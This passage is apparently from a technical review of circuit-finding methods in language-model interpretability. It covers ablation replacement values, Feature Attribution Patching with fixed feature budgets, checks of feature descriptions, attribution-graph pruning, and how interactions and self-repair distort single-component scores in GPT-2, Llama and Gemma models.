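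$$\mathrm{Net}(k) = \min\{1,\ \mathrm{Kill}(k)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0,\ \mathrm{Kill}_j(k)\}$$

Suppose patching a circuit gives a kill of 0.8 on IOI and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. Performance improved on the task with the negative value, which counts as 0 so that it can't offset damage elsewhere. The average damage to the four other tasks is 0.1, so net is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

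The two scores can lead to very different conclusions. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based ranking matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net was negative for three of them, partly because many of the same heads ranked highly for different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar lack of specificity with another test. It compared the drop in accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit with the drop after removing the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits of heads and MLP layers found with EAP-IG, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points.

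Net depends on the choice of other tasks. Two tasks that involve copying a name should share some heads, and a circuit that correctly includes those heads will have a lower net as a result. A low net is therefore stronger evidence against a circuit when the other tasks are unrelated to the circuit's own task.

### How the replacement value changes the score

All of these measures require a replacement value for the components outside the circuit, or for those inside it when testing completeness. The main options are zero, which removes everything the component contributes; its value on a corrupted prompt, which removes only what differs between that prompt and the original; and its mean over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across them. The effect of using a mean therefore depends on how varied those prompts are.

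Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier circuit studies and found that each removed components in a different way from all the others. They then tested the hand-found IOI circuit under several procedures. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%, using means and removing whole heads at particular token positions. Other reasonable procedures gave results from below 0% to above 100%:

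- Using values from single corrupted prompts gave lower scores than using means.
- Removing the edges outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than removing the nodes outside it. With edges at particular positions, which is closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the median was well over 100%.
- Ignoring token positions lowered the scores.
- Calculating the means from more prompts raised the scores.

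No single procedure is correct, as a small transformer studied by Miller and colleagues illustrates. The transformer was built to compute the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit under that procedure. It does count when the replacement value is zero, because this removes the position information and breaks the model. An earlier study tested search methods that replace values with those from other inputs, but it used the circuit for zero replacement as the correct answer, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit for replacement with values from other inputs, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

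The choice between ablating with zeros and ablating with means partly defines the task. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers should use zeros if they want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and means if they take that behavior for granted and want to know how the model selects between the names.

MIB evaluates every circuit with corrupted values, which favours methods that also use them to find the circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with corrupted values, 0.28 with means and 0.29 with constants learned to do as little harm as possible. In the model with a known circuit, where scoring doesn't involve replacing any values, the version with means did slightly better than the one with corrupted values (0.78 against 0.73). At least part of the large gap on GPT-2 small therefore probably comes from using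 corrupted values both to find circuits and to evaluate them.

Newer studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments with means in place of zeros, and its conclusions held. The accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. *Circuit Condensation* reports circuits that work with corrupted values but fail completely with means. On a task about completing Python documentation, a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 with means, while one of the same size in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

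The studies probably disagree largely because they replace different amounts of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. *Circuit Condensation* keeps a small circuit and replaces nearly everything else, and it suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges removed. If so, for the small circuits that matter most, kill and completeness should be fairly robust and faithfulness least reliable.

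Setting components to zero can also make an unimportant set of components look faithful. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept different sets of attention heads in a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters and set all other heads to zero. For several languages, keeping the heads with scores near zero preserved more accuracy than keeping any other set, including the proposed circuit. But removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that setting the other heads to zero may have removed interference, or that the model had redundant ways to do the task. Reporting kill, the damage done by removing a set, next to faithfulness would catch such cases.

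Replacement values affect the ranking as well as its evaluation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by removing them one at a time. On the study's own test, the ranking scored 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros, 0.691 when they were values from other prompts, 0.699 when they were random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 when they were means.

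The prompts used to compute a mean also matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers means to corrupted values because means give much more complete circuits. It also acknowledges the standard objections to means: an average may be a value that the component never takes, it can change performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the rest of the model may rely on.

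Features can be replaced with zero, which is their usual value, but the dictionary's error term is harder to handle. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* keeps the errors at their clean values when it removes features from Gemma-2-2B. On its prompts, the errors contained between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer, so the model can still receive much of the original activation after all its features are removed. If a test of faithfulness also kept the errors clean, a feature circuit would get credit for information that its features don't carry. Patching the errors along with the other components avoids this, but then a poor dictionary can lower the score of a good ranking.

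## Choosing a fixed number of features per prompt

Turning a ranking of features into a circuit requires a cutoff. The Prune, Interpret, Evaluate pipeline of Chen and colleagues fixes the cutoff in advance by keeping the $K$ highest-scoring feature occurrences on each prompt. Only those features go on to the compute-intensive steps, in which one language model describes each feature in words and another checks the description.

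### What a description costs

GPT-5.2 writes a description of each feature from the 40 passages that activate it most strongly, and GPT-5 mini tests the description on other text. This takes about 31,000 tokens per feature, 86% of them for the test, and costs 2.35 cents. At that price, describing every feature active on one IOI prompt would cost $98 for Llama-3.2-1B and $122 for Gemma-2-2B. Both totals are somewhat too high because they count a feature once for each position where it is active, although it needs only one description.

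The price per feature depends heavily on the setup. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about 50 dollars on 540 features, including 45 dollars on checking, or 9 cents per feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a small model revised each description four times for 0.6 cents, and the projected cost with the most capable models was just under 13 cents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a crude check based on text embeddings costs about 50 dollars per 100,000 features, or 0.05 cents each.

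The budget $K$ limits the feature occurrences kept on each prompt, but a researcher pays to describe each unique feature only once. With $K = 100$, the 2,000 IOI prompts give 200,000 kept occurrences. These come from only about 4,400 unique features in Llama and 4,000 in Gemma, so the average kept feature appears 45 to 50 times. Describing them all costs about 103 dollars for Llama and 94 for Gemma. Chen and colleagues compare this with about 12,300 and 10,000 dollars for describing the full dictionaries. A fairer comparison would be with the cost of describing only the features active on at least one of the prompts, since the others aren't needed to study this task.

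Describing the full dictionary is also a one-time expense that many researchers can share. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, already shows descriptions written by language models. Limited human attention is a better reason than expense to use few features per prompt, because lower prices won't make large circuits easier to understand. Chen and colleagues expect people to have trouble understanding circuits of 400 features or more.

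### Feature Attribution Patching

The pipeline ranks occurrences with Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), which extends the first-order score of an SAE feature to CLT features, which can write to several layers:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts, and take the difference in activation $\Delta a_f(t)$ for each feature $f$ at each token position $t$.
2. For every later site $s$ that the feature writes to, multiply this difference by the feature's write vector $W_f^{(s)}$. The result is the change that the feature makes to the model's activation at that site.
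3. Take the dot product of that change with the gradient of the metric at the same site and position.
4. Add up the results over all sites.
5. Sort the occurrences by the absolute value of this sum and keep the top $K$.

As a formula, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric and $h_s(t)$ for the activation at site $s$,

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big) \cdot \nabla_{h_s(t)} \mathcal{L}$$

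Suppose a feature writes to three layers and has an activation of 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the dot products of its write vectors with the gradients are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05, its score is $2 \times 0.35 = 0.7$. A feature that writes to two layers, with dot products of 0.3 and −0.3, would score zero because its effects at the two layers cancel.

A CLT feature writes only at its own token position. If a feature is active on an early name and the model predicts the answer ten words later, attention heads have to move its information to that later position, and the gradient includes their contribution. But the method ranks only CLT features, so the attention heads that perform most of the known steps in the IOI task don't count towards the fixed number of features.

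Adding up a feature's writes makes sense if the CLT replaces the MLP layers. In the original model, the same sum could count part of an effect twice, because a feature's write at layer 2 may cause the MLP at layer 3 to produce output that the CLT also attributes directly to the feature. Ameisen and colleagues warn about this problem in their own interventions and avoid it by calculating the changed MLP outputs once, at the start, and holding them fixed.

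FAP avoids the thousands of forward passes that exact patching needs for each prompt, but it is only about eight times faster. On a single GPU, 2,000 prompts took about 24 hours with FAP and 200 hours with exact patching. Ranking by activation value alone, which needs no gradients, also took about 24 hours, so most of FAP's running time probably goes to steps that the methods share.

### How well the small circuits work

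Chen and colleagues tested budgets from 50 to 800 on the IOI prompts and on a task about completing the documentation of a Python function. They used public CLTs for both models and compared FAP with three other rankings:

- **Activation magnitude** keeps the occurrences with the largest activation values and ignores their effects.
- **Exact patching** changes one feature at a time and measures the result.
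- **CLT-RelP** replaces the gradient in FAP with the coefficients of relevance patching (RelP).

They also tried a version of FAP that reranks the features near the cutoff by their joint effects.

The table shows the KL divergence at the last token on the IOI task, averaged over prompts. Lower is better.

| Model | K | FAP | CLT-RelP | Exact patching | Activation magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
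| Llama-3.2-1B | 50 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 400 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 800 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
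| Gemma-2-2B | 400 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 800 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

At $K = 50$, exact patching beat FAP in both models. FAP's advantage comes from features further down the list, and by $K = 200$ it was far ahead. A KL divergence of 1.33 is large. Roughly speaking, the circuit assigns the model's likely words about a quarter of the probability that the model does.

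The documentation task shows the same pattern. In Gemma, selecting features by activation magnitude scored 0.43 with 50, 100 and 200 features, so the additional features contributed almost nothing. FAP scored 0.41 with 50 features, only slightly better, and improved to 0.12 with 800.

The next table shows faithfulness on the IOI task. Higher is better.

| Model | Ranking | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 400 | K = 800 |
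|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | FAP | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CLT-RelP | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | FAP | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLT-RelP | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

With 50 features, FAP's faithfulness was under 0.3 in both models, so more than 70% of the behaviour was missing. If the corrupted prompts swap the two names, such low faithfulness would mean the circuit still tends to prefer the wrong name. Results also varied widely between prompts, especially in Gemma, where the standard deviation at $K = 50$ was 0.38. Faithfulness reached 0.76 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma with 800 feature occurrences, which is 19% and 15%, respectively, of those active on an average prompt.

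With 50 features in Llama, CLT-RelP and FAP have almost the same KL divergence, but FAP's faithfulness is nearly twice as high. CLT-RelP apparently selects features that reproduce the overall prediction about as well as FAP's but separate the two names less well. RelP also loses the large advantage over gradients that it had for whole MLP outputs, probably because gradients are already accurate for single features.

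### Why exact patching stalls

Exact patching does surprisingly badly with larger budgets, given that FAP only estimates what exact patching measures. Chen and colleagues found that most features had no effect when patched individually. On an average prompt, only about 185 feature occurrences in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a nonzero effect, or 4% and 6% of those active, so the rest are ranked in random order. They attribute the zeros to redundancy in the CLT, where other features compensate for the one that changed.

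This explanation is incomplete, because compensation would usually leave a small effect rather than exactly zero. A feature with the same activation on both prompts would have an effect of exactly zero, and rounding could also reduce a small effect to zero. But FAP kept finding useful features well beyond the 255th, so features that don't change between the prompts can't account for the whole gap.

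The exact-patching curve also flattens too early. In Llama, going from 50 to 200 features lowered the KL divergence only from 1.26 to 1.22 with exact patching, compared with 1.33 to 0.85 with FAP. The zeros can't explain this, because an average prompt has enough features with measurable effects to fill a budget of 200. A more likely cause is that the features with the largest individual effects don't work well together.

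### The comparison with random features

Chen and colleagues also selected features at random from those active on the prompt. Random selection needed about 4,000 features to match the KL divergence that FAP reached with 100. They call this a 40-fold compression and conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant.

That conclusion is too strong. At $K = 100$, faithfulness is only 0.34 in Llama and 0.39 in Gemma, so most of the behaviour depends on features outside the circuit. Random selection is also a very weak baseline, since 4,000 features are about 95% of the active set in Llama and 77% in Gemma. Selecting features by activation magnitude is nearly as simple as selecting them at random, and it beats FAP's 100-feature result with 400 features in Llama and 800 in Gemma. Compared with selection by magnitude, FAP's compression on IOI is at most fourfold in Llama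 and eightfold in Gemma.

A tight budget can also remove a feature that a person would want to see. One feature in layer 4 of Llama responds to the "and" that joins two names, as in a prompt that begins "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument". FAP keeps this feature at $K = 100$ but drops it at $K = 50$. Chen and colleagues argue that the smaller circuit loses part of the sentence's grammatical structure. This is a single example, and they don't report how much the feature contributes to the answer.

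### Checking the descriptions

The pipeline grades descriptions with three measures from FADE, a framework that Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, designed to separate different ways in which a description can fail:

- **Clarity** tests whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model sees only the description and writes example sentences, and the measure compares the feature's activation on these with its activation on control sentences.
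- **Responsiveness** uses existing text. A language model rates whether each sentence contains the described concept, and the measure tests whether the feature is more active on sentences that do. Ambiguous sentences don't count.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings to test whether the feature is strongly active only on the described concept. A feature that responds to several unrelated concepts scores low if the description mentions only one.

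Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $a_c$ is the activation on a random sentence with the concept and $a_n$ the activation on a random sentence without it,

$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

A score of 0 means that the description doesn't separate the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. If the sentence with the concept has the higher activation 90% of the time, the score is 0.8. Purity is the average precision. To compute it, the sentences are ranked from highest activation to lowest. At each sentence that contains the concept, the share of sentences so far that contain it is recorded, and purity is the average of these shares. A useless description still gets a purity equal to the overall share of sentences with the concept, so purity scores are harder to compare across features.

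Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" with the description "belt". Sentences written from that description would mostly be about clothing and wouldn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. The other two scores are high because, in existing text, the feature is active on sentences that contain the word "belt".

The table shows the average scores for the features that each ranking selected on the IOI task with $K = 50$.

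| Model | Ranking | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | FAP | 0.742 | 0.573 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Exact patching | 0.735 | 0.591 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CLT-RelP | 0.722 | 0.608 | 0.685 |
| Gemma-2-2B | FAP | 0.745 | 0.670 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Exact patching | 0.734 | 0.676 | 0.737 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLT-RelP | 0.733 | 0.691 | 0.756 |

FAP has the highest clarity in both models and the lowest purity and responsiveness, but all the differences are small. The number of features per prompt matters more than the method used to rank them. On the documentation task in Llama, going from 50 to 100 features lowered FAP's clarity from 0.733 to 0.631 and its purity from 0.540 to 0.397. Scores for the other rankings fell by similar amounts, so lower-ranked features are evidently harder to describe.

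Chen and colleagues wanted to test whether features that matter for a task are easier to interpret than features in general. Their tables don't show whether this is true, because they compare the rankings only with one another and not with a random sample of active features.

The pipeline also leaves out FADE's fourth measure, which tests whether raising or lowering a feature's activation makes the model write more about the described concept. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses all four measures. The fourth would be especially useful for circuits, because a description can be right about when a feature is active but wrong about its effect on the output.

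Automatic scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) examined a different test, fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. In stored results for 500 GPT-2 small features, passages that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marked words on average, compared with 1.9 in passages that did. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

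This flaw doesn't apply directly to FADE, which doesn't mark words. Xupeng Chen also found no evidence that it had put features in the wrong order. But the pipeline's scores would be more convincing with a similar control that shuffles the descriptions among the features and checks that the scores drop sharply. In a version of the tests without such cues, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right description and 0.013 when given a shuffled one.

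### Keeping a share of the total influence

Using a fixed number of features makes the amount of work predictable, but the share of the behaviour that those features cover varies from prompt to prompt. In their attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues instead keep enough features to account for a chosen share of the total influence on the output.

The method needs only one prompt. Its nodes are the active feature occurrences, the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library uses the ten most likely tokens as output nodes, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability.

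**Building the graph.** With the attention weights and normalisation factors held fixed, each feature's input is a linear sum of what the earlier nodes send it. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is therefore

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route from the source's write vectors to the direction that the target reads. These routes can pass through attention heads but not through other features. One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges. Unlike a first-order score, these values are exact for direct effects, as long as the attention weights really do stay the same.

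**Adding up influence.** Many important features act on the output only through other features, so direct edges to the output aren't enough. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total of the target's incoming edges:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|e_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |e_{s' \to t}|}$$

$A$ contains the paths with one step, $A^2$ those with two steps, and so on. Their sum covers paths of every length:

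$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The influence of a node is its entry in $B$ for each output token, averaged with the tokens' probabilities as weights.

Suppose an output token gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q. P gets half of its input from feature R, and Q gets all of its input from R. R has no direct edge to the output, but its influence is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, more than that of P or Q.

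To prune the graph, the method first keeps the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total score. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

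The table shows how the node threshold changes the graph for one prompt that has the model complete an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the input to influential nodes that the graph explains, counting input from errors and pruned nodes as unexplained. A higher score is better, whereas lower is better in the completeness test that patches a circuit.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
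|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 80% to 95% makes the graph more than four times as large. The completeness score of 0.70 for 55 nodes isn't comparable to FAP's faithfulness with 50 features, even though it looks much better. Completeness is calculated from the graph's edges, without running the model on the pruned circuit. Chen and colleagues didn't use this kind of pruning as a baseline, so their results don't show which method would choose the better 50 features.

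Ameisen and colleagues checked influence against interventions on 20 prompts, removing each feature in turn and measuring the change in the model's predictions. Influence predicted this change better than direct edges or activation values did. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing one had on the other. They held the attention weights fixed in these interventions too, so the checks can't detect effects that work by changing where a head attends.

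In practice, the threshold method also needs a limit on the number of features, because more features are active on longer prompts and the matrix of edges soon becomes too large. The circuit-tracer library lets users cap the number of nodes it explores. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a package page for the library, lists a default limit of 7,500 features. An average IOI prompt has fewer active features than this, so the limit would matter mainly for longer texts.

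### What the two selection rules favour

Influence uses absolute values, so opposite effects don't cancel. A feature that raises the right answer through one path and lowers it equally through another can have a large influence and no net effect. FAP sums the signed effects and takes the absolute value only at the end, so it would drop that feature. Someone who wants to understand the whole computation may prefer to keep it.

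The other difference is that FAP compares the prompt with a corrupted version. It gives a score of zero to features that are equally active on both prompts, so it leaves out much of what the model does on any sentence of that kind. An attribution graph of a single prompt keeps those features.

An experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests why this matters. Qwen-3 models were given prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should choose "an" because the next word is "accountant". The graphs contained features for "accountant", and setting these features to zero made the model less likely to produce a correct "an". Yet only a small share of the total influence passed through them. Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest passes through features that promote articles in general, both "a" and "an".

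A rule that keeps the most influential features could therefore fill a small circuit with features that predict an article in general, and leave out the ones that determine which article it is. Comparing the prompt with one whose answer is "a" would remove many of the shared features. Tracing the difference between the two logits, which circuit-tracer also supports, should have a similar effect.

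## Why single-feature scores miss interactions

A single-feature score measures the effect of changing one feature while everything else stays fixed. That effect can depend on the values held fixed, so two features can each score low and still matter a great deal together.

### Two features and one output

Suppose two features each have an activation value of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is also 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The scores depend on how the output combines the features:

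| The output | Formula | Noising effect of each feature | Denoising effect of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs both features (AND) | $f_1 f_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| needs only one of them (OR) | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| adds them up (ADDER) | $\tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 + f_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the AND case, corrupting either feature in the clean run breaks the output, but restoring only one in the corrupted run does nothing because the other is still corrupted. In the OR case, restoring either feature is enough to recover the output, but corrupting only one does nothing because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR circuits to explain why the direction of patching matters. They suggest that in real transformers, AND can describe a head that depends on an earlier one, and OR can describe redundant backup heads.

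Ranking features by noising alone misses OR interactions, and ranking them by denoising alone misses AND interactions. For example, suppose a model's output adds an AND of features A and B to an OR of features C and D, and 100 other features do nothing. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output contains A, B and either C or D. Noising ranks A and B at the top but gives C and D a score of zero, the same as the 100 useless features, so a third feature picked at random from those tied at zero has a 2 in 102 chance of being right. Denoising ranks both C and D at the top, although the circuit needs only one of them, and scores A and B the same as the useless features.

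Gradient-based scores have the same problem. In the clean run, the gradient for $f_1$ is $f_2 = 1$ in the AND case and $1 - f_2 = 0$ in the OR case, so attribution patching gives the same scores as noising. Most feature-level methods take gradients from the clean run, so they miss redundant features.

Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients gives every feature in the table a score of 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores if both features move along the path together. Both methods detect every feature here, but the scores no longer distinguish a feature that is necessary for the output from one that another feature can replace.

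### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues proved that the noising effect of any component $c$ equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \mathrm{INT}$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{LD}(\text{clean}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted},\ c \leftarrow \text{clean}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{clean},\ c \leftarrow \text{corrupted}) + \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted})$$

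The formula uses four runs, one for each combination of a clean or corrupted component with a clean or corrupted rest of the model. INT is the total difference between the two prompts minus both what the component restores alone and what the rest of the model restores alone. It is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the AND example, $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the OR example and 0 in the ADDER example. For the name mover 9.9, it is $0.294 - 2.575 = -2.281$, so the head contributes far less when the rest of the model is clean.

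Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream always carries other information past the component, and later layers process the sum nonlinearly. Let $\delta_c$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream. Then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_c^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_c\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|H\|$$

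where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or everything else stays the same, or if their effects simply add.

Zhang and Wang's curvature correction also uses second derivatives, but it multiplies them by the component's own change on both sides, as $\delta_c^\top H \delta_c$. It brings an estimate closer to the exact noising effect, which already includes the interaction. In the AND example, the output is linear in each feature separately, so the first-order score has no error to correct, even though that score comes entirely from the interaction.

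### Pairs, triples and larger groups

A circuit changes many components at once, which adds interactions among them. Write $N(A)$ for the noising effect of component $A$ and $N(A,B)$ for the effect of corrupting $A$ and $B$ together. Then

$$N(A,B) = N(A) + N(B) + I(A,B)$$

The pairwise term $I(A,B)$ is how much the noising effect of one component grows once the other is corrupted. In the AND example, it is −1, because corrupting both features has a total effect of 1, not 2. In the OR example, it is +1, because corrupting either feature alone has no effect, while corrupting both has an effect of 1. INT has the opposite sign in both examples.

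For a larger set $C$, the decomposition continues through every subset:

$$N(C) = \sum_{A} N(A) + \sum_{\text{pairs}} I(A,B) + \sum_{\text{triples}} I(A,B,D) + \dots$$

Pairwise scores can also miss interactions. If any one of three features can produce the output, corrupting one or two of them changes nothing, so all the single and pairwise terms are zero and the entire effect is in the triple term.

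The number of terms grows exponentially because each additional component doubles the number of subsets. Ten components have 10 single terms, 45 pairwise terms and 968 larger ones. The 4,188 feature occurrences on an average IOI prompt in Llama-3.2-1B form about 8.8 million pairs, and the total number of terms has 1,261 digits. Measuring all the terms would take one run per subset.

The same decomposition applies to faithfulness, because testing it involves corrupting every component outside the circuit at once. The result includes the effects of all interactions among those components, so it can't be calculated from single-component scores alone, even if those scores are exact.

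### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head with exact patching, so estimation errors play no part in their results. They then compared the two rankings of heads:

| Model and task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
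| GPT-2 small, IOI | The names swap | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium, IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

This fits the formula for INT, because similar prompts make $\delta_c$ and $\delta_B$ small, which makes the interaction small. But similar prompts also hide parts of the circuit, so choosing them isn't a solution. With swapped names, noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names instead.

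The next table lists some of the heads in the known IOI circuit. The corrupted prompts use three unrelated names. Ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) |
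| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) |

Noising underrates heads that copy the name. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank 4 to 12 under denoising but 15 to 128 under noising. Noising even makes head 9.6, one of the three name movers, appear to hurt performance. Ranking by absolute value would keep this head in a circuit, but with the wrong sign.

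Denoising misses some of the heads that detect the repeated name. It ranks only 5.5 of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there.

Giving all 144 heads their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but doing this to only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The smaller knockout did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The difference comes from the other 118 heads. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted, because they then favour the wrong name. The circuit's kill score is therefore about 1.29, although a score of 1 is supposed to mean as much damage as corrupting every candidate.

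Whole MLP layers interact as well. On a task about choosing a later year, replacing the output of MLP 1 in GPT-2 small with its mean lowered performance by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

Researchers sometimes test circuit-finding methods on transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a known program into model weights. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found no interactions in 99 of 129 such models. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add. A method that misses interactions can therefore do well on compiled models and still fail on trained ones.

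### Self-repair

Redundancy in language models is partly active, in that other components change what they do when one fails. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

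One study measured two effects of each layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays. The first was how much the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also lose an input, but in most layers it was smaller.

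In the examples studied, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

If backup components restore 70% of a removed component's effect, a component that contributes 1.0 to the logit appears to contribute only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this effect is usually still large enough to notice. With a fixed budget, though, its relative size matters, and a component that contributes 0.4 and has no backup would rank higher. McGrath and colleagues warned that removal effects are a poor guide to what the intact network does, and listed self-repair among features as an open question.

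Backup components can score higher than the components they replace. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured a noising effect of 0.74 for the group of backup name movers and 0.14 for the name movers. The order reversed when they also held some later heads at their clean values.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat a circuit as a network of AND, OR and ADDER gates. A gate consists of one component and the edges that lead into it. They use this to work out which edges a circuit needs:

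- The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate.
- The smallest circuit whose removal does the maximum damage contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

With a fixed budget, these goals compete. Every additional backup uses up a place in the circuit without making it more faithful.

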